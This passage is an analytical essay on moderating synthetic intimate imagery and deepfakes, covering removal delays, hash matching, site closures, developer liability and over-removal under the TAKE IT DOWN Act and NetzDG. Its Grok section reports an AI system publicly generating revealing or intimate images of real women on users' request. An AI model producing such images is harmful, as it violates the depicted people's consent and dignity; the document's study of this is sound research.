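Measurements of actual removals are less encouraging than the simulation. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined Facebook posts by 2,551 American news sources around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The study used daily records to identify when posts disappeared, and surviving posts on the same page to estimate how much engagement each missing post would otherwise have received.

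In the three weeks before the riot, 3,843 posts disappeared, after a median of 21 hours. Their removal prevented 21.2% of the expected engagement. The mean delay was 23.7 hours, and the simulation would predict that a delay of that length reduces exposure by about 60%. Part of the gap may arise because daily checks miss many posts that Facebook deletes within hours, while the simulation includes them. The researchers also couldn't tell why any particular post had disappeared or be certain that Facebook had removed it.

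61 viral posts accounted for 45% of the engagement with removed posts, and they stayed up slightly longer than the rest. In the hour before the typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 likes, comments and shares, compared with 7.5 for other posts. A moderator could therefore prevent far more exposure by checking the fastest-growing posts first. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) makes a similar argument against judging platforms by removal times, since hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. A fixed deadline gives platforms no reason to treat the two differently.

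Facebook tightened its rules after the riot and began removing older posts on 12 January. The removals made more than 30 hours after posting prevented only 0.6% of the expected engagement.

Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, repeated the exercise with the 2.6 million posts from 2023, which came from news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Removals prevented 24% to 30% of the predicted engagement. Edelson told Northeastern University that most of the removed posts were some kind of spam. A fake nude in a private group could spread quite differently.

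### Why removal within a day might still work

Schneider and Rizoiu, in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), are more hopeful. They modelled Twitter posts with the hashtags #climatescam and #americafirst as chains in which each harmful post leads to an average of R further harmful posts, much like the reshare rate. If removal lowers the rate to R′, the average chain, counting the original post, shrinks by a fraction of

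(R − R′)/(1 − R′).

If a tenth of the direct responses would have come after the removal, removal has the same effect as deterring one sharer in ten. The chain shrinks by 47% when R is 0.9, but by only 9% when R is 0.5, so late removal is most effective for posts that spread widely.

Half of the direct responses came within about 7 minutes for #climatescam and 14 minutes for #americafirst. In the model, removing posts after 24 hours still reduced harm by 29% for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst. For posts with an R above 0.8, the reduction could exceed 50%.

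These results depend on the long tail of responses. The fitted curve for #climatescam places about 14% of direct responses after the first day. On the same curve, removal after three days would still reduce harm by 24%, whereas with a constant half-life of a few minutes it would achieve nothing. But the curve also places about 3% of responses more than a year after the post, and the data covered only six months, so part of the estimated benefit is extrapolated.

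Schneider and Rizoiu disagree with Truong and colleagues less than it seems, because they study different delays. Schneider and Rizoiu ask what would happen if platforms removed every harmful post, and every harmful post descended from it, exactly 24 hours after it appeared. They treat 24 hours as the EU's rule, although the Digital Services Act sets no such deadline, and they allow no time for someone to find the post. Truong and colleagues use the delays platforms recorded, mostly weeks or months. They are more optimistic than Schneider and Rizoiu about a one-day delay, but they count views rather than further posts.

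### Slowing a post while someone checks it

A platform can also show a post to fewer people while it decides what to do. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) compares this with removal. It simulates different responses using a model fitted to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation about the 2020 American election.

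Removing everything about a false story 30 minutes after it went viral cut total posts by 93.8%, and removing it after four hours cut them by 55.6%. Reducing the story's virality by 10% after four hours, without removing anything, still cut total posts by 45.3%.

Such a small reduction in virality has a large effect because it compounds. Virality in the model represents how visible a story is, and the expected number of posts grows exponentially with it. In a hypothetical case where virality contributes 5 to the exponent, lowering it by 10% reduces new posts by 39% in that five-minute step. Fewer posts then make the story less visible in the next step. A 10% cut in virality is therefore not the same as a 10% cut in views, and a platform would have to experiment to find which change to its feed lowers virality by 10%.

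Both measures lost most of their effect when the platform acted on only a fifth of the stories. Combining modest steps, including slightly slowing 5% of the content, removing some posts, prompting users and banning repeat offenders, reduced posts by 53.3%. Nobody has tested these predictions on a live platform, and the model excludes the quieter discussion before and after the bursts.

Slowing the spread of a reported nude would let the platform act before it has checked the claim. In the earlier example, the image has a half-life of 24 hours and the victim reports it after one day. If the platform cuts the image's visibility by 80% at once and removes it 48 hours later, it prevents 42.5% of the views, compared with 12.5% from removal alone. If the report is false, the platform can restore the image, which will have lost 30% of its views. An adult performer might accept that loss more easily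 than a candidate whose genuine video vanished from feeds two days before an election.

Platforms can also slow posts that are spreading fast, even if nobody has reported them. This could shorten the wait before notice, which a removal deadline can't do. But it would not help a girl whose fake nude reaches 30 classmates in a group chat, because 30 views are too few to trigger it.

### Why late removal can still help a victim

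Most of this research measures the early burst of attention on a feed, but people also find images by searching, sometimes years later. Sargsyan and colleagues cite an older study in which randomly chosen YouTube videos took 43% of their time online to reach half of their views. At that pace, a video online for five years would have taken more than two years to reach half of its views.

*On the Dynamics of Social Media Popularity* (2014) suggests two reasons why videos that YouTube removed over copyright got views early: many were television shows and trailers that people wanted to see immediately, and some viewers may have hurried to watch before YouTube took them down. A fake nude of a celebrity might attract a similar rush. One of a private person, posted under her full name, could instead turn up whenever somebody searches for her name.

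Suppose such an image gets 1,000 views in an initial burst with a half-life of one day, and then two views a day from searches for five years. Removal after a month comes far too late to limit the burst, but it prevents about 3,590 of the 4,650 total views, or 77%. The later viewers may matter more to the woman in the picture than the first thousand strangers, because they may include an employer or a new partner. Removal can therefore help her a lot even if it barely changes the platform's exposure statistics.

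Late removal helps the victim of a political fake less, because voters cannot change their votes after the polls close. Fraudulent posts can claim new victims each day they stay online, and the posts TikTok removed as fraud had a mean removal delay of 54 days.

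## Copies, altered versions and moves to other sites

Removing a fake nude after a month can prevent most of the views it would have had over the years, but only if nobody has saved it. Anyone with a copy can post it again, on the same site or another, and the victim then has to find and report it again. Platforms can catch some of these copies by hash matching.

### How hash matching works

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. When a platform removes an image, it can add the image's hash to a list and check the hash of every later upload against that list.

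Exact hashing treats the file as a string of bits. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* lists MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 as algorithms that child protection organisations commonly use. Changing a single bit produces a different hash, so these algorithms almost never match two different images, but they miss any copy that differs at all. Many platforms compress pictures on upload, so people who save a picture from one site and post it on another often change the file without meaning to.

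Perceptual hashing compares what pictures look like. PDQ, an algorithm that Facebook released in 2019, works roughly like this:

1. It shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values, which discards colour and fine detail.
2. It breaks the grid down into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to narrow stripes, and keeps 256 of the broadest.
3. For each pattern, it records a 1 if the pattern's strength is above the median and a 0 if it isn't.

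A program compares two pictures by counting how many of their 256 digits differ. Facebook suggests in its documentation that 31 or fewer differences should count as a match. If the digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, about 128 would differ, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is about 12 standard deviations below that, so chance matches should be extremely rare, although two shots from the same photo session may well match.

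In the tests in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), resizing and converting images changed at most about two digits of the hash, a fifteenth of the threshold. Cropping and rotation changed the hash far more, because they move the light and dark areas. A platform can store hashes of mirrored and rotated versions, but the tests showed that it would then have to change its threshold substantially. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) describes an attack on PDQ and similar algorithms using more than a million images. The attackers could alter pictures so that any threshold loose enough to catch the altered versions would also produce an unacceptable number of false matches.

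None of this helps against a new fake. If a man runs the same photograph through a nudifying app again, he gets a different picture of the same woman, and its hash will usually be very different from the first picture's.

| What someone does with a fake | Exact hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the file unchanged | Match | Match |
| Resizes it or changes the format | No match | Match |
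| Crops, rotates or mirrors it | No match | Often no match |
| Films a video off a screen | No match | Often no match |
| Makes a new fake from the same photograph | No match | Usually no match |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms a duty to remove "known identical copies". If that phrase means identical files, the duty covers only the first row of the table and would miss many copies that people have saved and reposted. If it means pictures that look identical, the duty also covers the second row. A cropped version needs a new report on either reading. The Act also doesn't require a platform to warn other platforms about an image it has removed.

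### StopNCII

StopNCII, a free service that Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, fills part of that gap. An adult selects an intimate image of herself, her device calculates its hash, and the service sends the hash to participating platforms without receiving the image. If someone uploads a match, the platform reviews it under its own rules. The service was protecting two million images by late 2025, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*.

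A woman whose former partner threatens to publish her photographs can submit their hashes before he does. If a platform checks uploads immediately, nobody there would see the pictures. But Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out that this works only for images the victim has. She usually won't have a fake until somebody shows it to her, so for synthetic imagery the service mostly prevents reposting.

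The service uses perceptual hashes for photographs but MD5, an exact hash, for videos, so trimming a second off a video is enough to avoid a match. Its *FAQ* suggests also hashing a few screenshots to catch the thumbnails that accompany videos. It warns that cropping a photograph or adding a filter may prevent a match, in which case the victim has to hash the new version too.

SWGfL wants platforms to share the hashes of images they have verified after a takedown request. One successful report could then protect a victim on many sites, but one platform's mistake could also remove a lawful picture from all of them.

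### The Christchurch video

The best figures on mass re-uploading come from a real video. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. A user first reported the video 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The video had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it, but a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

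Facebook removed about 1.5 million more copies in the first 24 hours, according to its *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). It blocked over 1.2 million during upload and took down about 300,000 after they had appeared. Matching thus stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook found and a smaller, unknown share of all copies, since nobody can count the ones it missed. The company didn't say how many people saw the 300,000. If each got just ten views, together they got 750 times as many views as the original.

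Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president who wrote the update, said the company had found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some people kept editing it to avoid detection, while many others changed it by accident when they filmed a television or recorded their screen. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack to catch screen recordings (Sonderby, *Update on New Zealand*, 2019), and it shared the 800 versions with other companies. Soundtrack matching doesn't work on still images, which make up much of the synthetic intimate imagery in circulation.

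By the end of September Facebook had removed 4.5 million items related to the attack, 97% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes anything Facebook missed, and Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found copies still on the site a year after the attack. The removals also included news reports that had no graphic content and would normally have complied with Facebook's rules, according to RNZ's *4.5m Christchurch mosque attacks related pieces of content removed from Facebook* (2019).

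Even imperfect matching could greatly shrink a cascade that spreads by re-uploading. If a platform blocks a fraction c of the copies, the reshare rate falls from R to R(1 − c). With an R of 0.9 and 80% of copies blocked, the average cascade shrinks from 10 shares to 1.2. If half of the people whose upload fails succeed with an altered version, the average is 2.2. That is still a much bigger reduction than most of the earlier estimates for deterrence.

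But Facebook knew exactly which video to look for, had about 15,000 people reviewing content, and could ban the video without asking whether anyone had consented to it. A fake of a private person would attract far fewer uploads, but probably nobody except the victim would be looking for new versions.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

Hash matching also doesn't block copies on sites that don't use it. MrDeepfakes, for years one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, opened about a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. Many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025, saying a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier.

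For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected weekly activity data from three other websites between November 2024 and September 2025 to find out what happened next. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board. The paper calls the others Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. All three have sections for different kinds of sexual material, so the researchers could compare the sections where people share or request synthetic imagery with the other sections.

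Their method, called synthetic control, looks for a weighted mix of the other sections that followed the same course as the section of interest before the event. If those sections had x₁, x₂, … posts in a given week, the expected number for the section of interest is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual and expected numbers after 28 April, the date of the House vote.

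A gap can also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each other section as if the event had affected it. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the event. A section that ranks first out of 27 has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
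| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Posts rose well above expectation in three sections. The rise was equal to about half of average weekly posts in the Website A section, a third in the 4chan section and a little over a tenth in the Website B section. The other two sections of Website B showed no significant change. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board and classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic intimate imagery, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

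The evidence is weaker for some of these increases than for others. On 4chan, 0.100 was the lowest p-value possible with ten sections, so the result could not have met the usual 0.05 threshold. The site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery is hard to distinguish from a response to the vote three days later. Users of Website B choose their own labels and may have started to avoid "fakes" and "celebrities".

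On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. When the researchers moved the start date to that deadline, the gap in posts was 763 a week, nearly the same as before. Better image generators could also have caused the increase. Synthetic control can't rule this out, because better generators would increase posts in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections.

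Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it. They didn't follow individual users between sites, though, and some of the new contributors had probably never used MrDeepfakes. An earlier count found that 1,880 people had posted media on MrDeepfakes, while a gap of 111 newly active contributors a week on Website A alone adds up to about 2,560 over the 23 weeks after the vote. Some of these may be the same people returning after a break, since anyone who had not posted for two months counted as newly active, and others may have only watched on MrDeepfakes.

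The study can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure. The prospect of prosecution may have deterred some people while the closure sent others to the remaining sites. The data end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to remove images on request, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on any of the sites. Website A seems to ignore removal requests, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. Threads on 4chan disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. The new duty could make a difference on Website B, which already appears to honour most requests.

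### Piracy sites and sex advertising

Two older cases turned out similarly. German police closed kino.to, a very popular site for pirated films, in June 2011. The economists Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert tracked the web browsing of about 5,000 Germans and found that piracy fell significantly but soon recovered, as existing rivals and new sites took over. People bought only slightly more from legal services. The market also split among more sites, which would have made a second round of closures more expensive.

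FOSTA, a 2018 American law, imposed a form of liability based on knowledge by removing part of Section 230's protection from websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Two large sex advertising sites stopped operating within about two weeks of its passage. A study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, as summarised by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased at foreign sites outside American jurisdiction.

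In both cases the closure removed a supplier but left the demand. Even a short interruption helps a victim if the image of her never reappears on the new site. None of these studies tracked individual images, so they can't show how often that happens.

People who make fakes also move their tools to other sites. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, users exchanged LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image generator to depict a particular person from as few as 20 photographs. After Civitai, a large public library of such files, banned those that depict real people, users made their own and shared them through file-sharing services. The researchers found guides linking to 156 of these files, which targeted 141 female celebrities.

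Only 0.4% of the requests for images on this board succeeded, but people who asked how to make them often got help. Of 71 users who began posting their own fakes during the study, 40 had already been in contact with someone who taught or shared tools. The teaching may not have caused them to start, since people who want to make fakes seek out teachers. Still, closing a gallery of images leaves many of its users able to make new ones, for which no platform has a hash.

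### Private messages

Most of the methods described so far fail in encrypted chats, because the company running the service can't see what people send. StopNCII doesn't cover encrypted chats either. An app could compare images with a list of hashes on the user's own phone before encrypting them. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would have checked photographs on users' phones for known child abuse images as they were uploaded to its cloud storage, but it dropped the system the next year after critics warned that governments could add other material to the list.

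A messaging service can slow forwarding without knowing what a message contains. Since 2019 WhatsApp has let people forward a message to at most five chats at a time. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. WhatsApp reported that the number of such messages then fell by 70%, but it did not report how many were harmful. People can still forward a message repeatedly, or save a picture and send it as new.

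These limits work best against media that spreads widely, such as a fake recording of a politician. They hardly affect a fake nude at a school, because a pupil can reach everyone in their year with one message to a WhatsApp group, which can have more than 1,000 members. In such cases the law depends almost entirely on deterring the pupils.

### When making an image also publishes it

Usually, someone makes a fake privately and then decides where to post it. On X, a user can instead reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same public thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* measured how often this happened between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Its sample of about two million public conversations with Grok included 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image that the researchers could still retrieve.

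An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations, and a researcher who checked each one confirmed that 1,526 involved synthetic intimate imagery, or 3.05% of the full set. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. If all of those were consensual, excluding them leaves 2.94%. The true figure could be somewhat different because only one person did the checking and had to judge what counted as "intimate". The study covered only public conversations and didn't measure how widely people reshared the images.

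Many requests were for small changes instead of nudity. About 60% were for more revealing clothes or more exposed skin, and 15% were for a change of material, such as making a dress transparent. A filter for explicit words would miss many of these requests. Some of the resulting pictures may also fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers nudity and sexual conduct but not a woman in a bikini.

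The 3% was measured after X announced restrictions in January to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. The researchers had no earlier sample, so they could not tell whether the restrictions had reduced the problem. X had also limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, which should make offenders easier to identify. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat requesters for 56%. Suspending a small number of accounts could therefore have prevented a good part of the abuse.

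When one request both generates and publishes an image, there is no time between the two steps for a hash to block it. The user who typed the request can hardly claim not to know that the image is synthetic. Because the platform's own system produced the image, a court may also decide that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content, doesn't apply.

### Making developers liable

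*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) proposes that victims sue the companies that develop image generators. It argues that the people who make fakes are hard to find and often have no money, while Section 230 protects platforms. Developers profit from the tools, can foresee the abuse and can change the design more cheaply than anyone else can prevent the harm.

The proposal is based on product liability. American courts can treat a product as defective if its maker left out a cost-effective safety measure, such as a safety catch on a handgun. For image generators, the proposal calls for developers to make each output traceable to the user who made it, for instance through a watermark, and to stop users from turning a photograph of an identifiable person into sexual material. A victim could claim either compensation or the profits the company made by omitting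 these measures, without having to show that the company knew about the image of her. The safeguards would work before the first copy existed, so they would avoid the problems of delay and altered versions.

A developer could argue in its defence that software is not a product. American courts have not settled this point, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in 2025. The developer could also argue that the user caused the harm. Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors compare the developer to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and can be liable even though a child pulled the trigger. The comparison suits an app sold for undressing people better than it suits a general image editor with millions of lawful uses.

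Compensation is another obstacle, because American product liability rarely covers emotional harm without a physical injury. Courts limit such claims partly to avoid an endless number of plaintiffs. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that in these cases the plaintiff is always the person in the picture, which seems a good answer for intimate images. They concede it works less well for political fakes, where much of the harm falls on the public and the First Amendment protects a lot of the speech. They hope traceable outputs would make political fakes easier to recognise too.

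The hardest problem is open models, which anyone can download and run at home. Users can remove the safeguards, and researchers have shown that watermarks can be removed too. Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors suggest that a developer should escape liability if its licence forbids removing the safeguards. They also expect the extra effort to deter most casual users, especially teenagers. That may be true of a teenager who wants a picture within a minute, and if so, liability would be useful against commercial nudifying apps. But on the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, experienced users publish step-by-step guides and answer beginners' questions. One man asked how to make realistic sexual images of people he knew. Another user told him to follow the guide and said he had already made a LoRA of every girl he knew.

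## Why platforms remove lawful content and how often

People who learn from those guides will keep making new fakes, and victims will keep asking platforms to remove them. A platform that granted every request would help these victims most, but it would also delete any lawful post that somebody complained about. How close a platform comes to granting every request depends largely on the consequences it faces for removing lawful posts and for leaving unlawful ones up.

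### What each mistake costs

Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a post and decides without investigating. Let p be the chance that the post is unlawful, F the penalty for leaving an unlawful post up, and v the post's value to the platform, which is mostly advertising income. A platform that cares only about money removes the post if

p × F > v.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the penalty F is $53,088. If a post is worth 10 cents to the platform, and the platform is certain to be penalized for every valid request it refuses, it removes the post whenever p, the probability that the request is valid, is above about two in a million. It would therefore grant requests it was almost sure were false.

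Legal scholars call this collateral censorship. Balkin (1999), in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments*, used the term for cases where one private party silences another because the state might otherwise hold it liable for the other's speech. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains that an intermediary gives in more easily than a speaker because it can be liable for the speech but gets only a small part of the benefit. For example, a platform that earns ten cents from a comedian's video won't risk a lawsuit over it, even if the comedian thinks the risk is worth taking.

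No regulator catches every violation, though, and wrongful removals can cost a platform something too. Let e be the chance that the authorities find and penalise a violation, and w the cost of removing a lawful post, for example because an angry user leaves. The platform then removes the post if

p × e × F > v + (1 − p) × w.

The table keeps the post's value at 10 cents. The other figures are invented, apart from the $53,088.

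| Assumption | Platform removes the post if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds |
|---|---|
| Every violation penalised | 0.0002% |
| 1 violation in 1,000 penalised | 0.19% |
| 1 in 100,000 penalised | 19% |
| 1 in a million penalised | It never removes the post |
| 1 in 1,000 penalised; each wrongful removal costs $5 in lost users | 8.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 penalised; 1 wrongful removal in 1,000 costs a $25,000 fine | 32% |

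Weak enforcement protects lawful and unlawful posts equally. In the fourth row, the platform would ignore even a request it knew was justified.

A platform can also pay someone to review a post. If a moderator earns $20 an hour and needs three minutes, a review costs $1, and a platform that considers only money won't spend $1 to avoid losing 10 cents on a wrongful removal. But if a wrongful removal costs it another $5, and the authorities penalise one violation in 1,000, a reliable review is the cheapest choice whenever p is between about 2% and 80%. Making wrongful removals more expensive therefore helps mainly by giving the platform a reason to review the post.

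This model leaves out a lot, including bad publicity, the cost of being investigated whatever the outcome, and staff who want to get the answer right. It also assumes that a review can settle whether content is lawful, which is doubtful when that depends on whether a woman consented.

### False complaints sent as a test

Researchers have tested the incentive by complaining about plainly lawful material. In 2003 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, with one British and one American host. They then complained from a free email address in the name of an invented Mill foundation. The British host removed the page within a day, according to EDRi (2004), a European digital rights group. The American host asked for a statement under penalty of perjury, which the researchers did not provide. It might well have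 removed the page if they had made the false statement.

Two hosts are a small sample, but a larger Dutch test had a similar result. *ISP Notice & take down* (Nas, 2004) describes how the digital rights group Bits of Freedom uploaded an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli to ten internet providers. The page stated that the work was in the public domain. A fictitious legal adviser with a Hotmail address then claimed the copyright on behalf of a nonexistent society.

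Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, which he hadn't asked for. Only XS4ALL showed any sign of having looked at the page. Of the other two that left the text up, one distrusted the complainant's Hotmail address and the other never dealt with the complaint. Two providers made the complainant fill in a questionnaire about his claim and accepted his answers without checking them.

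For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent flawed takedown notices to seven prominent intermediaries under rules that the Indian government had issued that year. Six of them removed more than they needed to. According to a survey of such studies by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, some of the removals were based on clearly invalid legal claims or included material that the notice had not mentioned. The Centre for Internet & Society, the Bangalore group that hosted Dara's research, attributes this to uncertainty in the rules, which led intermediaries to over-comply to limit their liability. In 2015, the Indian Supreme Court addressed this problem by requiring a court order or government notification before intermediaries had to remove content, but this caused the delays that Dalal and Dutta criticise.

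These tests probably overstate how often hosts remove lawful content in real disputes. Bits of Freedom's invented customer never replied when a provider contacted him, and Nas expects that most real customers would reply or take the material down themselves. The test also covered only ten providers, so even if Bits of Freedom had chosen them at random, the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. And the tests measure the share of false complaints that hosts grant, not the share of removals that are mistaken. If hosts grant 70% of false complaints and all genuine ones, about 7% of removals are mistaken when a tenth of complaints are false, and about 41% when half are false.

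### Platforms that often refuse

Large companies refuse many removal requests. Under the European "right to be forgotten", people can ask search engines to stop showing certain pages when somebody searches for their name. *Three Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2018), a study by Google staff, reports that people asked Google to delist about 2.4 million web addresses and Google delisted 43% of them. Some refusals are expected because the law requires Google to weigh privacy against the public interest. Google also risks little by refusing. According to the Stanford list, few people go to a data protection authority after Google rejects their request, and the authorities often side with Google.

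Platforms don't always remove reported material, even under the threat of copyright damages. Reddit removed 55% of the items that rightsholders reported in the first half of 2026 (Van der Sar, *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*).

In 2025, before the American removal duty began, Microsoft received 1,086 requests to remove intimate images, real or synthetic, and acted on 723 (67%), according to its *Digital Safety Content Report*. Microsoft doesn't say why it didn't act on the rest. Ten years earlier, it accepted 338 of its first 537 requests (63%) and said that most of the others were not about non-consensual pornography, according to Windows Central's *Here's how Microsoft's crackdown on 'revenge porn' is going so far*.

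A service that reads its requests may find that about a third of them don't qualify. This figure can't tell us how much lawful material a less careful service would delete, because some requests probably concerned something that wasn't an image, or a page that was already gone. But it is a useful baseline. If the share of requests Microsoft accepted jumped to 95% for 2026 with no change in the kind of requests it received, fear of the FTC would be a likely explanation.

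### Germany's experiment with hate speech

From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required big social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. The maximum fine was €50 million. Critics predicted that platforms would delete whatever people reported.

In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed 27% of about 215,000 items reported under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), Facebook 21% of 1,704 and Twitter 11% of about 265,000. Echikson and Knodt (2018) concluded that the law had not led platforms to remove reported posts without first checking them.

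The main reason is probably that the fines were for systematic failures rather than individual posts. A platform therefore risked almost no penalty for a single wrong refusal, much as in the rows of the table where penalties are rare. The best-known fine, €2 million against Facebook in 2019, was for reporting complaints incompletely. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets its penalty per violation, which gives platforms more reason to worry about a single request if the FTC enforces it that way.

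The low removal rates don't rule out over-removal either. People reported many lawful posts, and some of the 27% that YouTube removed may have been lawful. Platforms also checked posts against their own rules before they considered German law, and may have tightened those rules to avoid legal trouble.

A 2024 report by the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, seems to show that platforms remove lawful comments on a huge scale. Its researchers collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in three countries over two weeks in the summer of 2023 and recorded which ones later disappeared. They judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal. Truong and colleagues reproduce the figures.

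| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Legal share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

These percentages are not error rates. As Truong and colleagues point out, some people may have deleted their own comments, and page moderators can delete comments too. Platforms may also remove legal spam or insults that break their rules, and they would do so without any law. Sweden had no law with NetzDG's deadlines and fines, yet the share of deleted comments that were legal was nearly as high there as in Germany. But YouTube comments disappeared almost three times as often in Germany as in Sweden. The law may have caused this difference, or the German channels may have attracted more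 spam.

NetzDG also seems to have done some good. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that posts became less hateful after the law took effect. The study also compared places where the far right had many social media followers with places where it had few. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. The effect is small, and other changes in those places could have contributed to it, but it is rare evidence that a removal duty reduced harm offline. The study didn't measure how much lawful speech Germans lost as a result of the law.

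### Nudes, satire and genuine footage

If platforms grant every properly completed request, the share of removals that are mistaken equals the share of requests that are unjustified. That share should be fairly low for fake nudes, since a woman usually knows whether she agreed to have a picture of herself published. Most mistakes will probably involve adult performers, when a former partner, a rival or someone who disapproves of pornography sends a request in their name.

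Satire is a harder case because a complaint can be honest and still be wrong. A politician may correctly report that a clip is synthetic, depicts him and was made without his consent, but whether it may stay up depends on a legal exception that a moderator has to apply in a few minutes. Experience with copyright suggests that lawful clips could be removed as a result. Erickson and Kretschmer tracked 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012 and found that 40.8% had been removed within four years, about a third of those because of copyright notices, although many of the videos should have qualified for an exception.

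Someone who reports genuine footage as fake often knows it is genuine, but the moderator doesn't. Players of the online listening game that Müller and Choong studied mistook about 36% of real recordings for fakes and recognised about 71% of fakes. Suppose moderators were equally accurate and half of the complaints about political recordings were false. Out of 100 complaints, they would remove 36 fakes and 18 genuine recordings, so a third of their removals would be mistakes. They would also leave 14 fakes up. Moderators can do better by asking who recorded the clip or finding a second recording of the same event, but both take time.

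It would also be reasonable to accept more mistaken removals for some material than for others. If leaving an unlawful post up does H times as much harm as deleting a lawful one, removal does less harm on average whenever p, the probability that the post is unlawful, is above 1/(1 + H). If leaving up a fake nude is ten times as bad as deleting a consensual one, removal is justified above about 9%, so many justified removals would turn out to be mistakes. Deleting a genuine political recording may do as much harm as leaving up a fake one, in which case the threshold is 50%. A platform that faces a penalty for one violation in 1,000 and no cost for wrongful removals will remove a post once p exceeds 0.19%. That is far below both thresholds, and it does much more damage when applied to political recordings.

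### The dispute over the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Much of the criticism of the Act follows from this imbalance. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day the removal duty began, argues that the Act's short deadline and one-sided penalties will lead platforms to remove reported content without investigating. It considers LGBTQ people and sex workers most at risk, and notes that President Trump vowed to use the Act against unflattering posts about himself. EFF and eleven other groups, including the Authors Guild and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, had raised similar objections with the Senate before the Act passed.

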